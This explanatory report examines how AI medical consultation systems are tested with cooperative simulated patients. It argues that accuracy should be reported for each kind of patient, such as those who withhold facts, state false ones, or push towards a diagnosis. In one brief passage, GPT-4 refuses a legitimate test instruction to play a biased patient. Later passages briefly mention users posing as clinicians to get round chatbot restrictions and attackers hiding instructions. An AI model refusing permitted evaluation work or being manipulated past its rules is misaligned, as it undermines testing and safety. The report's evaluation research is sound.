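# Reliability of AI medical consultation across patient populations: why diagnosis should be tested with realistic patients

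## How medical AI is tested and who plays the patient

In an AI medical consultation, a computer system asks a person about a health complaint, then suggests a diagnosis or advises how urgently the person needs care. The system is now usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write replies. Members of the public consult general-purpose chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and at least one large teaching hospital has tried a system designed for medical consultations.

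The patient in a test of medical AI is often a second language model, which works from a written list of facts and answers each question truthfully and in plain words. Real patients forget or omit details, describe them oddly, or arrive convinced that they have cancer, and a system that does well with the cooperative simulated patient may do worse with them. The size of any drop in performance, and which patients it affects, matter for safety because test scores are much of the evidence available before release.

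The doctor model is the AI system under test. A simulated patient is a language model instructed to play a patient from a case file, which lists the medical facts about that patient.

AI consultations end in different kinds of answer, and the kind affects the score. Some systems give a differential diagnosis, which is a list of possible conditions ranked by likelihood. Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, asked for three to ten conditions and measured how often the right one came first, in the top three and so on. Other tests require a single disease name, which is a stricter standard. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, found the final diagnosis somewhere on their system's list in 90% of cases, but in its top three in only 75%. Still other systems give a triage level,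 which says how urgently the patient needs care and from whom. A triage level can be right even when the diagnosis is wrong. Under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, can kill, whereas sending a healthy person to hospital wastes time.

### From the exam hall to the clinic

Exam questions are the least realistic test. MedQA, a widely used collection, takes its questions from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Each question describes a patient's history and symptoms, and the model picks one of four or five answers. Scores rose from 38.1% in September 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023, compared with a human pass mark of 60% (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024, *AgentClinic*).

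A vignette is a short written description of a patient's situation. The model reads it and names a diagnosis or an urgency level, often in its own words, without answer options to help it. However, the model still cannot question the patient, and the vignette's author has already picked out the facts that matter.

In a dialogue with a simulated patient, the doctor model starts with little more than a complaint and has to ask for the rest. CRAFT-MD, which Shreya Johri and colleagues first posted in 2023, was an early test of this kind. It turned dermatology questions into conversations between a doctor model and a simulated patient, and another model graded the result. Other specialties took up the method. In *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, a model answers neurosurgery exam questions as vignettes, with and without answer options, and then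 as interviews modeled on CRAFT-MD.

AgentClinic, Schmidgall and colleagues' test, divides each case among four language models. In one case, the doctor model is given only the patient's chest pain and shortness of breath. A second model plays the patient, a 45-year-old smoker whose chest tightened while he was out with his dog. A third has the test results and provides them on request. A fourth has the correct diagnosis, a blood clot in the lung, and checks whether the doctor model reached it.

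Diagnosing a patient through dialogue is much harder for a model than answering exam questions. When Schmidgall and colleagues turned MedQA questions into dialogues, accuracy fell in the worst cases to below a tenth of the original, and a model's exam score was a poor guide to its dialogue score. For the journal version of *AgentClinic*, Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) read a sample of GPT-4's dialogues and counted how many of the relevant facts came up. The average was 67%, with 72% when the diagnosis was right and 63% when it was wrong. This modest gap suggests that poor questioning explains only part of the failures.

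A standardised patient is a trained human actor who plays a patient from a script. Medical schools use them in the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), in which students move through stations, each with its own task, while examiners mark them against a checklist. Tu and colleagues, at Google, used this format to test AMIE, their diagnostic chatbot. Twenty actors played 149 scenarios by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a primary care physician, without knowing which was which. AMIE's lists of diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians', and specialists rated it higher on 28 of 32 measures.

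The actors were unusual patients, though, because they were medical students, residents (doctors still in specialist training) and nurse practitioners, all with OSCE experience. When AMIE diagnosed from the physicians' conversations instead of its own, its diagnoses were about as good. It seems that both AMIE and the physicians could get the necessary facts from patients like these, and that the test therefore compared how well they interpreted those facts.

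The latest AMIE study with actors, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), moves the consultation to video, with 100 scenarios in the main run. Its designers added visual and audible cues to each scenario. A grimace or a cough can reveal something the patient has not said, and a doctor cannot see or hear either in a text chat.

Members of the public can also play the patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked laypeople to consult chatbots about vignettes as if the cases were their own. The participants identified relevant conditions far less often than the same chatbots did alone. They chose their words and questions much more freely than an actor with a script does, but they were not ill.

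Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE with real patients. In their study, 100 people with urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic typed their complaints to AMIE up to five days beforehand. A physician watched every chat over a shared screen, ready to stop it, but never had to. Brodeur and colleagues list what actors fail to reproduce, including varied ways of talking, anxiety, and differences in how well people understand medicine and technology. But their own entry rules made the patients rather similar. Participants had English as their primary language, used the clinic's online portal, and had a device other than a phone. Clinic staff had already judged that they did not need emergency care, and the study excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints.

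### One simulated consultation, step by step

Simulated patients are cheap enough for a team to run thousands of consultations. *ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes its instructions and several transcripts, so readers can follow a consultation from beginning to end.

The software first draws a disease from a database that links diseases to symptoms. A language model then writes a case file for a patient with that disease, including age, sex, occupation, past illnesses, family history, symptoms and examination findings. The simulated patient is instructed to open with one or two symptoms in a short everyday sentence, to avoid naming the disease, and to hold back everything else until the doctor model asks.

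In one transcript, the hidden disease is rickets, a softening of children's bones usually caused by a lack of vitamin D, and the simulated patient speaks as the child's parent. The parent reports that the child sweats heavily around the head at night and seems irritable all the time. The doctor model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, has up to 15 turns. On each turn, it asks a question, requests an examination or a test, or gives a diagnosis, which ends the consultation.

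The parent answered no to questions from Llama 4 Scout, the doctor model, about fever, cough and weight loss. When asked about diet, the parent said the child had little dairy and no calcium supplements, which was the best clue in the conversation. The doctor model requested a calcium level, and a separate examiner model, which supplies the test results, reported it as normal. Calcium can be normal in rickets, but the doctor model turned to questions about palpitations and trembling hands. It ordered general blood tests, a brain scan and a urine test for stress hormones, which were all normal, and on the eighth turn diagnosed a dysfunction of the autonomic nervous system. Its questions never covered the child's legs or time in the sun, and it never requested a vitamin D level or an X-ray.

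Each consultation is scored in two ways. The diagnosis is marked right or wrong, and a judge model, a language model that scores the conversation, reads the transcript alongside the correct answer and awards up to 100 points. Thirty points are for the correctness of the diagnosis, 20 for backing each conclusion with evidence, and 10 each for exploring the complaint, taking a full history, justifying the tests, considering alternatives and admitting uncertainty. Tang and colleagues used five judge models, dropped the highest and lowest mark under each heading and averaged the rest. The rickets consultation got the diagnosis wrong and scored 35. The judges' marks correlated with those of three human experts at 0.80 to 0.87, which is close agreement. The judge model in AgentClinic only answers yes or no to whether the AI's diagnosis and the correct one are the same disease.

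The parent in this transcript answered every question immediately, truthfully and to the point. Tang and colleagues wanted such answers because if the patient always matches the case file, any mistake must be the doctor model's. That reason is sound, but it means the score describes performance with only one kind of patient. Across 15 doctor models, accuracy ranged from 48% to 73%, while none averaged more than 3.8 out of 10 for the completeness of its history. An incomplete history may reduce accuracy only slightly when every answer is true.

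The team's quality checks do not establish whether the simulated patients behave like real people. Five clinicians reviewed 200 cases and found 93.5% of them realistic, but their instructions defined realism as symptoms and findings that fit the typical picture of the disease. A patient who gave a confused account would presumably have counted as a fault. Tang and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the language model behind the patient and the examiner, and the doctor models kept nearly the same ranking (rank correlations of about 0.95). The ranking is therefore unlikely to depend on a quirk of one company's model, although all three models played the same cooperative patient.

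### How ordinary instructions produce a cooperative patient

A language model playing a patient will be cooperative even if its prompt, the instructions it receives before it starts, doesn't tell it to be. For a simulated version of their trial, Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o an adapted version of the CRAFT-MD patient prompt, which they considered the state of the art. In a few lines, it tells the model to play a patient without medical knowledge, stay in character, avoid revealing that it is working from a vignette, put medical terms into lay language, and keep its remarks short. The strictest line is "Do not generate any new symptoms or knowledge, otherwise you will be penalized".

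Each instruction is sensible. If a simulated patient invents a rash, the answer key no longer fits the case. But forbidding invention also, in effect, prevents honest mistakes, such as misdating the start of the pain or mixing up two drugs. The instruction to use lay language produces plain speech, but patients don't quite talk that way, because the model is translating an accurate description, while a person starts from a sensation and may never find the word for it. No instruction demands complete answers, but the vignette stays available to the model throughout the conversation, so it is unlikely to forget anything.

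Other teams gave simulated patients more explicit instructions. Tu and colleagues, who also used simulated patients to train AMIE, told them to answer "honestly". *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (Liao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) lists what the simulated patient must do after each kind of move by the doctor model. If the question concerns something in the case file, the patient gives the information, and if the file doesn't mention it, the patient says no. If the question is vague, the patient asks for a more specific one, and if the doctor model recommends a test for which the file has no result, the patient follows the advice. Liao and colleagues then graded simulators on measures such as accuracy and honesty, so more cooperative simulators scored better, more or less by construction. The rule for missing information is odd,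 because someone who didn't know whether their grandmother had thyroid disease would say so, whereas the simulated patient says the grandmother didn't.

A cooperative patient, real or simulated, has four properties:

- Truthful: nothing the patient states conflicts with the facts of the case.
- Complete when asked: a question brings out everything the patient knows on that point. The patient need not volunteer it, and the parent in the rickets case did not.
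- Clear: the doctor model can tell what the patient means, however simple the vocabulary.
- Accepting: the patient answers the questions, has no rival theory to defend and goes along with the advice.

A patient may lack only one of these. For example, someone may speak truthfully and clearly about everything except alcohol, or answer every question in full but refuse to believe the diagnosis.

AgentClinic already included biased patients in 2024. Schmidgall and colleagues wrote instructions for 24 biases (23 in the journal version), some for the doctor model and some for the patient. One simulated patient has read about its symptoms online and remains convinced that it has cancer, whatever the doctor thinks. Others distrust the doctor for reasons such as the doctor's gender or medical school. When GPT-4 played the doctor, patients with fixed ideas, such as the belief that they had cancer,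 lowered its accuracy only from 52% to 48%. The drop may be small partly because some simulated patients were less difficult than intended, since GPT-4 openly refused to follow the instruction in 25 of 215 dialogues on gender bias.

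## What reliability across patient populations means

A diagnostic system is reliable across patient populations if its accuracy holds when the illness stays the same and the patient changes. To measure this, a tester takes one case file, such as a blood clot in the lung after a long flight, and presents it through several patients. One answers every question in full, another never mentions the flight, and a third insists the problem is a pulled muscle. The tester repeats this over many case files and calculates the group accuracy, the share of correct diagnoses for each kind of patient. In a reliable system, the group accuracies are both high and close together. A system that is right half the time with every kind of patient has no gap between groups, but it is too inaccurate to use.

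Studies in clinics can't easily hold the illness constant. If a chatbot does worse with 80-year-olds than with 30-year-olds, this may be because older people have more illnesses at once, not because they describe them differently. Actors and simulated patients can present the same illness in every group, so any gap in performance comes from the patient.

Some of that gap may be unavoidable. If the patient hides the flight even when asked directly, a good physician could miss the clot too. The miss still counts as an error, because the patient is in the same danger. But for a fair comparison, physicians have to see the same difficult patients.

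### Consistency, worst groups and harm

Consistency here means giving the same answer when the same facts are worded differently. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call this prompt robustness in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. They score it as accuracy on reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. They use "consistency" for repeated runs of an identical task. A system that succeeds in a fraction p of the runs scores (2p − 1)² on that task, which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

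By that measure, a doctor model that misses the same blood clot on every run is perfectly consistent. Rewording tests are limited in a different way, because all the facts still reach the system. When a patient omits the flight, the doctor model receives different facts and should ask another question. Consistency is worth having, but it covers only a small part of patient variation.

Average accuracy pools everyone in the test. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) defines it as the average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training data. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the group accuracies. Machine learning researchers adopted it because a network can be highly accurate on average and still fail consistently on atypical groups, as *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group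 Shifts* (2019) describes. In that study, training for the worst group while keeping the network from fitting its training examples too closely raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. Average accuracy remained high, so a good average does not always require a poor result in one group.

A tester can calculate worst-group accuracy without knowing how common each kind of patient is. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) includes the mathematical result that the worst possible mixture of groups consists entirely of the worst group. So if the group accuracies are right, changing the mix of patients cannot push overall accuracy below the lowest of them. But worst-group accuracy is noisy, and a tester who divides patients into 40 small groups will probably find one with a terrible score by chance.

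None of these measures accounts for how much harm an error does. Telling someone with a heart attack to rest at home counts the same as sending a healthy person to hospital. Rabanser and colleagues account for severity by multiplying the probability that a system breaks a safety rule by the average severity of the violations, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the danger of a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes AI agents' failures as mostly benign, with a few catastrophic. Medical errors plausibly follow the same pattern, which is a good reason to report under-triage separately from diagnostic accuracy.

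### Accuracy in use

The accuracy that patients actually experience depends on the group accuracies and on how many patients of each kind there are:

accuracy in use = sum over patient kinds of (share of patients × group accuracy)

The shares add up to 1. A test with only cooperative patients measures accuracy for one group, which gives one term of the sum. It provides no information about accuracy for the other groups, however many cases it contains.

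Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients of three kinds.

| Kind of patient | Share | Group accuracy | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 60% | 90% | 540 | 60 |
| Leaves out important facts | 30% | 75% | 225 | 75 |
| States false facts | 10% | 55% | 55 | 45 |
| All patients | 100% | 82% | 820 | 180 |

The cooperative-only test would show 90% accuracy, while accuracy in use is 82%. The error rate in use is therefore 18% rather than 10%, which means 80 more wrong answers per 1,000 patients than the test would suggest. Patients who state false facts are a tenth of patients but account for a quarter of the errors. If we also assume that their errors are mostly dangerous, with a severity of 1, and that everyone else's have a severity of 0.25, this tenth of patients bears 57% of the harm.

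Choosing between systems by their scores with cooperative patients can also lead to the wrong choice. A rival system might score 86% with cooperative patients, 82% with those who leave things out and 75% with those who state false facts. It would score four points lower than the first system with cooperative patients, but its accuracy in use would be higher, at 83.7% compared with 82%.

Accuracy in use changes with the shares, even if the software stays the same. At a clinic with shares of 30%, 40% and 30%, the first system's accuracy in use would be 73.5%. Nobody knows the true shares well, so it makes sense to publish the accuracy for each group and let each clinic try its own estimates of the shares.

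Measured accuracy can differ a good deal between patient groups. *MedDialBench* (2026), a test of five doctor models over 7,225 dialogues, found that simulated patients who made things up lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 3.4 times as much as those who withheld information. When patients combined fabrication with another difficult behaviour, accuracy fell by more than the sum of the separate drops in 35% to 44% of eligible cases. Patients who both withhold and fabricate therefore need their own row in the table, because a tester can't work out the accuracy for them by adding the two separate drops.

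### When a cooperative score is good enough

The overstatement is the sum, over the other kinds of patient, of each kind's share multiplied by how far accuracy for that kind falls below accuracy for cooperative patients. In the invented example, that is 30% of 15 points plus 10% of 35 points, or 8 points. The overstatement can also be close to zero or negative.

One possibility is that almost all users are cooperative. This might be true of a tool for nurses who enter findings they have already checked. It holds less strictly when a clinic screens people before they reach the AI, as the Boston clinic in Brodeur and colleagues' study did.

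Another possibility is that the doctor model copes with the patient's behavior. It may ask about the flight in three different ways until the patient remembers, or request a scan that settles the matter whatever the patient believes. Some shortfalls in tests are small. GPT-4, for example, lost four points with AgentClinic's fixed-idea patients. Even if a third of all patients were like these, accuracy in use would be little more than one point below the score with cooperative patients.

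Some patients may also be easier to diagnose than the cooperative one. A simulated patient typically waits for the right question, but a talkative person may mention the flight in the first message. If enough people do this, they could offset the patients who leave things out.

Finally, the test cases may be harder than everyday complaints. A score on rare diseases with cooperative patients could then be lower than accuracy in real use, although accuracy would still differ between kinds of patient. All of these conditions are plausible, but a test with only cooperative patients can't establish whether any of the first three holds.

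### Why averages hide small groups

If accuracy is 90% for 99% of patients and 8% for the remaining 1%, the average is still 89.2%, which would give a reader no reason to suspect a problem.

A machine learning model's accuracy for one group can be as low as 8%, at least outside medical consultation. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports an experiment on groups defined by race and income, in which ordinary training gave an average accuracy of about 55% but only 8% for the worst group. One of the groups, Black people with incomes above $50,000, made up about 1% of the data. A standard training method that focuses on the worst group raised that group's accuracy to 56% and the average to 70%.

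The records may also not identify the groups that matter. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) uses "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets of cases within a dataset, and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise points out that failures on medical images don't always match the labels developers have. The problem is probably worse for consultations, because a hospital records age and sex but rarely whether a patient understated their drinking. With simulated patients, testers can sort the results by this behaviour because they wrote the instruction to understate drinking.

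Even a correctly labelled group can contain different kinds of cases. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tests the effect of this by changing the mix of bird species within a minority group of photographs. One method scored slightly higher than the others in worst-group accuracy on the original photographs, but its score dropped by about 34.7% after the change. "Patients who leave out important facts" is surely at least as mixed a group, since forgetting to mention a tablet and concealing a pregnancy call for different questions.

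### How many cases each group needs

Suppose a tester wants to show that a doctor model rarely makes a dangerous error, such as telling a person with a heart attack to stay at home, and sees no such error in n cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

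With 300 clean cases, the bound is about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) puts the exact number needed at 299. It also calculates that 138 clean cases should double the odds that the failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, and that 458 should multiply those odds by ten.

If an AI makes no errors in 300 consultations with cooperative patients, the result supports an upper bound of about 1% on its error rate with cooperative patients, but no bound for other kinds of patient. In drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends applying this calculation, known as the rule of three, to age and gender subgroups as well as to whole trials. Supporting the same bound for each of three kinds of patient would require 900 consultations without an error, and ten kinds would require 3,000.

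A random sample must be very large to measure reliability well in small groups. If a group makes up 10% of users, a random sample of 300 will include about 30 of its members. If none of the 300 consultations contains an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 1% overall but about 10% for that group. The tester would need about 3,000 users to get 300 from the group. With simulated patients, the tester can instead create as many of each kind as necessary.

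The cases must also be independent. Running 30 case files ten times each produces 300 dialogues but covers only 30 illnesses, and the repeats mostly measure consistency. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical treatments, also calls for checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. For example, a judge model that marks only the final diagnosis would miss dangerous advice given earlier in the dialogue.

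Measuring ordinary accuracy takes fewer cases than measuring rare dangers, but still more than many small studies have. If a system is right for 75% of 30 patients, the 95% margin of error is about 15 points either way. With 300 patients, it is about 5. Comparing groups takes more cases. If the system's true accuracy is 90% in one group and 75% in another, testing 30 separate cases in each gives a margin of about 19 points on the difference, so the real 15-point gap could easily be mistaken for chance. With 100 cases in each group, the margin is about 10 points. Using the same case files for both groups usually narrows the margin, because hard cases then affect both scores.

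### What reporting guidelines require

Journals use reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper should disclose. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* counted 27 for medical AI from 2020 to 2025. Four are especially relevant to AI consultations, and they differ in how they address patient subgroups.

The firmest reporting guideline is TRIPOD+AI, which covers studies of models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. Under the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (2024), authors should justify their sample size and report performance with confidence intervals, both overall and for key groups, such as those defined by sex or ethnicity. If the development data lacked certain groups, the checklist calls for evaluating the model in those groups.

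*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends TRIPOD+AI to language models but drops the subgroup requirement from the item on performance, which covers only results on pre-specified measures or from human evaluation. Sociodemographic groups appear in an item on data processing, and fairness appears in one on interpreting the results. An expert panel meets every three months to consider changes, so the requirement would be easy to restore.

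CHART, set out in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025), is the guideline closest to this subject. Under CHART, researchers should explain how they chose the sample size and report any evaluation for harmful, biased or misleading responses. None of its 39 subitems calls for results to be reported separately for different kinds of patient.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers diagnostic tests. Its checklist includes the precision of each estimate and analyses of how accuracy varies, but it lists bias and fairness assessments only "if undertaken". Another item concerns whether the data reflect the target condition as it occurs among intended users. Because that item is about the illness, a dataset could satisfy it even if every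 patient described the illness perfectly.

A study could therefore follow all four guidelines and still test an AI only with cooperative patients. "Key subgroups" in TRIPOD+AI could include people who withhold information, but the guideline's examples are sociodemographic, and few authors are likely to read the term so broadly. Studies often fail to meet even the existing items. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* checked 23 studies in kidney medicine against TRIPOD-LLM and found that few had addressed fairness, bias or the practical setting in which people would use the model.

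## How real patients differ from cooperative ones

Testers need to define the kinds of patient before they can report accuracy for each one. One way is to classify patients by what happens to the medical facts on their way to the doctor model. A cooperative patient is truthful, complete when asked, clear and accepting, and real patients can fall short on any of the four. The table uses invented lines from a patient who developed a blood clot after a long flight and has had chest pain for four days.

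| Kind of variation | What happens to the evidence | What the patient says |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A true fact never reaches the doctor model | "I've mostly been at work lately." |
| False information | An untrue fact reaches it | "It only started this morning." |
| Unclear expression | A true fact arrives in a form that is hard to interpret | "It sort of catches me, here, when I go up." |
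| Pressure on the conclusion | The facts arrive intact, with a push towards one answer | "It's a pulled muscle. I just need a painkiller." |

*MedDialBench* uses the first three kinds, which it calls information deficit, information pollution and communication friction. It has no separate category for the fourth, and counts a patient who denies a finding as a source of false information. This leaves out patients who report every symptom accurately but still steer the consultation towards the wrong answer.

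*Beyond Idealized Patients* (Li, Jie and colleagues, 2026) found many such patients in four collections of real and role-played consultations in English and Chinese. One patient asked, "Do you think I could have meningitis or something?", because it was the first thing that came up on Google. Another said several doctors had advised quitting smoking, but that it wasn't going to happen. Even though neither patient hides or distorts a symptom, the doctor model may accept the patient's diagnosis without checking it, or drop good advice because the patient dislikes it.

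Patients can play symptoms down by offering an opinion about them, such as "It's probably just my age", which puts pressure on the conclusion. They can also do it by giving false information, such as saying "It hardly hurts" when they are in severe pain.

People can also give false information in good faith. One patient in Li and colleagues' collection says their blood sugar is under control at "eight hundred". That would be an emergency in the units American clinics use, so either the number is wrong or the blood sugar is not under control.

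### Cases that are hard to classify

Suppose a patient who drinks heavily is ashamed of it and says no when the doctor asks about alcohol. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026), a system for simulating difficult patients, treats this as non-disclosure caused by stigma, and its patient admits the drinking after some sympathetic questions. By motive, the patient is withholding, but this report classifies behavior by what the doctor model is told, so the "no" counts as false information. A flat denial gives the doctor model a reason to rule out alcohol, whereas changing the subject leaves the question open. If the patient admits the drinking before the diagnosis, the denial mainly makes the conversation longer.

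Calling diabetes "sugar" is an easier case. The patient is reporting a condition they have, so the wording is unclear at most, and a doctor model that knows the phrase still gets the information. Mansouri and colleagues make the same distinction when they check their simulated patients' replies. They accept everyday versions of the facts, so a patient whose record lists chest pain may say "my chest feels heavy", and one who takes a blood pressure drug may call it a blood pressure pill. They count it as an invention if the same patient mentions a diabetes pill but does not have diabetes.

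Vague dates are harder to classify. In another of the paper's examples, a forgetful patient turns "three days ago, Tuesday morning" into "I don't know... maybe last week?" A wrong date is false information when the patient states it confidently. This date may well be wrong, but the patient is obviously guessing, which is a warning to check it, so the answer is closer to unclear expression.

Some contradictions may come from misunderstood terms. Li and colleagues quote a parent who says the family has added a little millet porridge to a child's diet, and then says they haven't added any complementary foods. "Complementary foods" was the doctor's term, and the parent may not have known that it includes porridge.

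### What a patient does and who the patient is

The four kinds describe behaviour. Many simulators start instead from a description of a person. Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *PatientSim*, built 170 patient profiles from real hospital records and combined them with personas that vary along four axes:

- Personality: impatient, overanxious, distrustful, overly positive, verbose or neutral.
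- Language proficiency: basic, intermediate or advanced.
- Recall of medical history: high or low.
- Confusion: normal or highly confused.

Kyung and colleagues combined six personalities, three language levels and two recall levels into 36 personas. They added a 37th, the only highly confused one, and gave this patient a neutral personality, intermediate language and high recall, because confusion is otherwise hard to tell apart from impatience, weak language or a poor memory.

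None of these axes determines how a patient will behave. *MedDialBench* points out that someone with low recall may still cooperate fully. They might say "I can't remember, but my daughter has the list", which would delay the doctor model only a little. A distrustful person may answer every question curtly but truthfully.

Test designers have to assume how each type of patient will behave. In *MoBayes* (2026), which tests a diagnostic system on personas adapted from PatientSim, the distrustful patient withholds information and the overanxious one over-reports symptoms. The verbose patient goes off on tangents and also has low recall, so either trait could cause a wrong diagnosis.

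Won, Kook and Jo (2026), in *Think Like a Doctor*, thought that PatientSim's simulated patients often gave more diagnostic detail than real patients do. They instructed the simulated patients to be vague about where a symptom is, what it feels like, when it began, how long it lasts, and what makes it better or worse. After interviewing physicians, they also let fluent patients diagnose themselves instead of describing their symptoms in detail, so in their version a more fluent patient can be less informative.

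A tester who wants to know whether a system serves older people worse has to compare older patients with younger ones. To find out why the system fails, the tester has to vary one patient behaviour at a time and keep everything else the same.

### Ordinary patients and deliberate attackers

*MedDialBench* calls its difficult patients "adversarial", a word computer scientists often use for inputs designed to make a system fail. Li and colleagues describe the behaviours they collected as "not adversarial by intent" and attribute them to normal differences in health knowledge, expectations, emotion and ways of talking. An attacker, by contrast, might hide instructions in a message or try to trick the model into ignoring its safety rules.

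The line between ordinary patients and people trying to break the system is not always clear. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025), a study of 11,000 health conversations with chatbots, mentions users who pose as clinicians to get round a chatbot's restrictions on health advice. Someone who fakes back pain to get a sick note also deceives the doctor on purpose. Both probably belong with ordinary patients, because they want something from the consultation and are not trying to break the system.

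A tester can estimate accuracy in use by weighting each ordinary behaviour by how often it occurs, even if nobody knows that frequency well. This weighting doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker looks for whatever works and then repeats it, however rare it is among ordinary users.

Some simulated patients behave more like people trying to cause a misdiagnosis than like ordinary patients. In *MedDialBench*, a language model with access to the clinical details of each case wrote the patient's false statements. A patient with positional vertigo, a harmless inner-ear cause of dizziness, might report slurred speech and blurred vision, which suggest a brief stroke-like episode. Real patients exaggerate, but few would know which symptoms to invent. The large drops in accuracy that *MedDialBench* found with invented symptoms may therefore overstate the effect of ordinary exaggeration.

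### How common missing information is

To calculate accuracy in use, a tester needs the share of consultations in which each behaviour occurs. Medical research has mostly measured other things.

The main figures on how often patients withhold information come from two online surveys of American adults in 2015. In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) asked people whether they had "ever avoided telling a health care provider" any of seven things. Of 2,011 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, 81.1% had, as had 61.4% of a second sample of 2,499 people aged 50 or over.

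*MedDialBench* cites these figures to justify its withholding patients, but they are almost certainly far too high for a single consultation, because they include someone who kept quiet about their diet once, 20 years ago. None of the seven items is a symptom. The two most common were disagreeing with a recommendation (45.7% and 31.4% in the two samples) and not understanding instructions (31.8% and 24.3%), and both usually come after a diagnosis. Deliberately leaving out a medication, which 15.5% and 10.4% had done, is probably the item most relevant to diagnosis. The question covers silence and lying together, so the answers don't separate missing information from false information.

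Women, younger people and those in worse health were more likely to have withheld something. Education made no significant difference in either sample, which is a reason to be cautious about guessing behaviour from a persona.

People might tell a chatbot more than they tell a doctor. The most common reason for withholding information was not wanting to be judged or lectured, which people gave for 81.8% of omissions in the first sample and 64.1% in the second. Many also didn't want to take up the clinician's time. Both worries are presumably weaker with a chatbot. But software doesn't remove two other reasons, which were that people hadn't thought the information mattered (about a third of omissions or slightly more) and that they hadn't wanted it in their medical record (about a third).

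Chatbot conversations are also short. In Paruchuri and colleagues' collection, 55% consisted of a single turn, and the average user message was 24 tokens, or under 20 words. When a user leaves after one message, a doctor model can't follow up. Other users added the decisive detail late. One asked how to reduce a lab value and only afterwards mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and said that nothing could be done. The chatbots may contribute to this by not asking for context, since *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that laypeople valued being asked even when it delayed the answer.

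### How reliable patients' memories are

Poor memory leads patients to give incomplete or false histories. Mansouri and colleagues cite a 2002 article by Barsky, which reports that patients under-report past symptoms, merge separate episodes and recall events that never happened. They also cite a 2020 study by Day and colleagues, in which people recalled only 17.4% of the strokes found by brain imaging. Forgetting can't explain the whole gap, because some strokes cause no noticeable symptoms.

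In *How accurate are patient histories?*, Neugut and Neugut asked emergency-room patients about earlier hospital admissions that the researchers already knew about. Of 114 patients, 71 (62%) answered accurately. Findings like these probably carry over to chatbots fairly well, because people's memories are much the same whoever is asking. A user at home can check the label on a pill bottle, but a general-purpose chatbot usually has no hospital record to compare with the answer.

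### What health literacy figures measure

Unclear expression is harder to count. Mansouri and colleagues cite a 2006 report by Kutner and colleagues, which found that 36% of American adults have limited health literacy, meaning they have trouble understanding and using health information. This doesn't establish how many of them describe their symptoms unclearly, because someone can struggle with a hospital leaflet and still describe chest pain clearly. Limited health literacy could also be less common among chatbot users, if people who find reading and writing difficult are less likely to type out a health question.

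### How often patients over-report symptoms

*MedDialBench*, citing Merckelbach and colleagues, reports that symptom exaggeration and fabrication occur in 15% to 50% of clinical assessments, depending on context. *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees*, a systematic review, estimates that exaggeration affects about one in three of these evaluations, though it rates the evidence as low in certainty. These evaluations often decide disability or injury claims, so the people examined often have money at stake, unlike most chatbot users.

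Dandachi-FitzGerald, Hoes and colleagues (2026) studied 168 patients who had psychological assessments at a Dutch hospital (*Alexithymia, self-reported external gain expectations, and overreporting on symptom validity tests*). On a questionnaire about rare or extreme mental symptoms, 26.2% scored above the cut-off for over-reporting. On a scale of rare bodily complaints, only 3.6% did. The second figure is probably the better guide for a general medical chatbot, although about half of these patients had mood disorders. Surveys of the general public produce higher figures because they cover a whole lifetime. In *Prevalence Estimates of Symptom Feigning and Malingering in Spain*, about a third of respondents admitted faking symptoms at some point.

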